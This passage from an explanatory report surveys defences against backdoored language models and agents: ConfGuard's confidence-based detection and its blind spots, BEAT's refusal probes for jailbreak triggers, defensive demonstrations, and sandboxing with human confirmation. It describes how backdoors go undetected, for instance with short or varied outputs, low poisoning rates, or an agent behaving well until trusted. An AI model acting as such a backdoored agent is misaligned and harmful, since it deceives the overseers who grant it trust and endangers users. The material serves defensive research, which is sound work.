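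ConfGuard adds almost no delay and needs only the probability of the most likely token, so a customer can use it with an online service that provides those probabilities. It also worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-chat, although its false alarm rate with Qwen was 19% on CommonsenseQA.

ConfGuard's main limitation is that it can detect a backdoor only if the attacker's output is long and nearly the same every time. All three outputs in the tests had fixed wording. Jailbreak responses and slanted opinions don't, so ConfGuard would have little to detect. A single wrong word would also be too short for the 10-token rule, as would any other very short output.

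The sign could also be weaker when only a small number of examples are poisoned. On CommonsenseQA, detection came close to 100% only when about 15% of the data was poisoned, though on the other two datasets it was high at every rate tested. With 100 poisoned examples and three passes over the data, the model would see the attacker's output 300 times instead of 3,000.

False alarms may be more common in practice because the tests limited answers to 50 tokens. On UltraChat, the false alarm rate was 5.3%. If every stretch of 50 tokens had the same independent chance of an alarm, a 500-token answer would set one off about 42% of the time:

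$$1 - (1 - 0.053)^{10} \approx 0.42$$

The real rate could be higher or lower, but legal boilerplate, standard code and famous quotations contain long stretches that a model can predict with near certainty. A defender could require a longer run, but might then miss shorter outputs.

### Probes and demonstrations

BEAT uses the suspect model's refusals to look for jailbreak triggers. It attaches each incoming request to a harmful question that the model normally refuses. If the model's response to the harmful question changes sharply, the request probably contains a trigger. Like RAP, this relies on a trigger's ability to override the rest of the text, but it doesn't require a fixed set of labels. It needs extra runs of the model, and it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that inserts insecure code or slanted opinions, because such backdoors don't affect refusals.

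Defensive demonstrations are meant to weaken the backdoor rather than detect it. The defender puts a few correctly answered examples of the task before the user's request, hoping the model will follow them instead of the trigger. This requires no access to the weights, but it does require clean examples that resemble the request, which are much easier to collect for a sentiment classifier than for a general chat model.

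### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent with a backdoor can do damage only through its tools. A developer can therefore limit those tools from outside the model, where a trigger can't switch the limits off. For example, an agent that edits code might run in an isolated environment with no passwords, no access to other files and connections only to approved websites. The software around the agent can also require a person to confirm risky actions, such as running a downloaded program, deleting data or sending money.

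These limits apply to the agent's actions, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger or even whether there is a backdoor. They work the same way for models of any size. They also protect against the model's ordinary mistakes and against malicious instructions in a web page the agent reads. For example, blocking programs from unknown sources could stop an attack through the command-line backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues, even if the model produced the attacker's command every time.

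User confirmation is less reliable than a firm block because people make mistakes, especially when they have to approve many harmless actions. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the trigger appeared in setup requests, where running a script looks fairly normal, and the largest model produced the attacker's command in about half of single attempts. If the user rejected 90% of those commands, about 5% of triggered requests would still lead to an attack, and the chance of at least one success in 14 such requests would be about 51%.

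Limits on tools also don't prevent harm from actions an agent is allowed to take. A coding agent needs to write code, so it can add a security flaw to a file it has permission to edit. An agent that sends emails can leak information to an approved address or slant a summary. Developers can catch some of this by testing the code and reviewing the agent's work before anyone uses it.

Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. If it can't install software or reach new websites, a person has to do those parts of the job, so developers have a reason to loosen the limits on the agents they trust most. A backdoored agent that behaves well whenever the trigger is absent could easily earn that trust.
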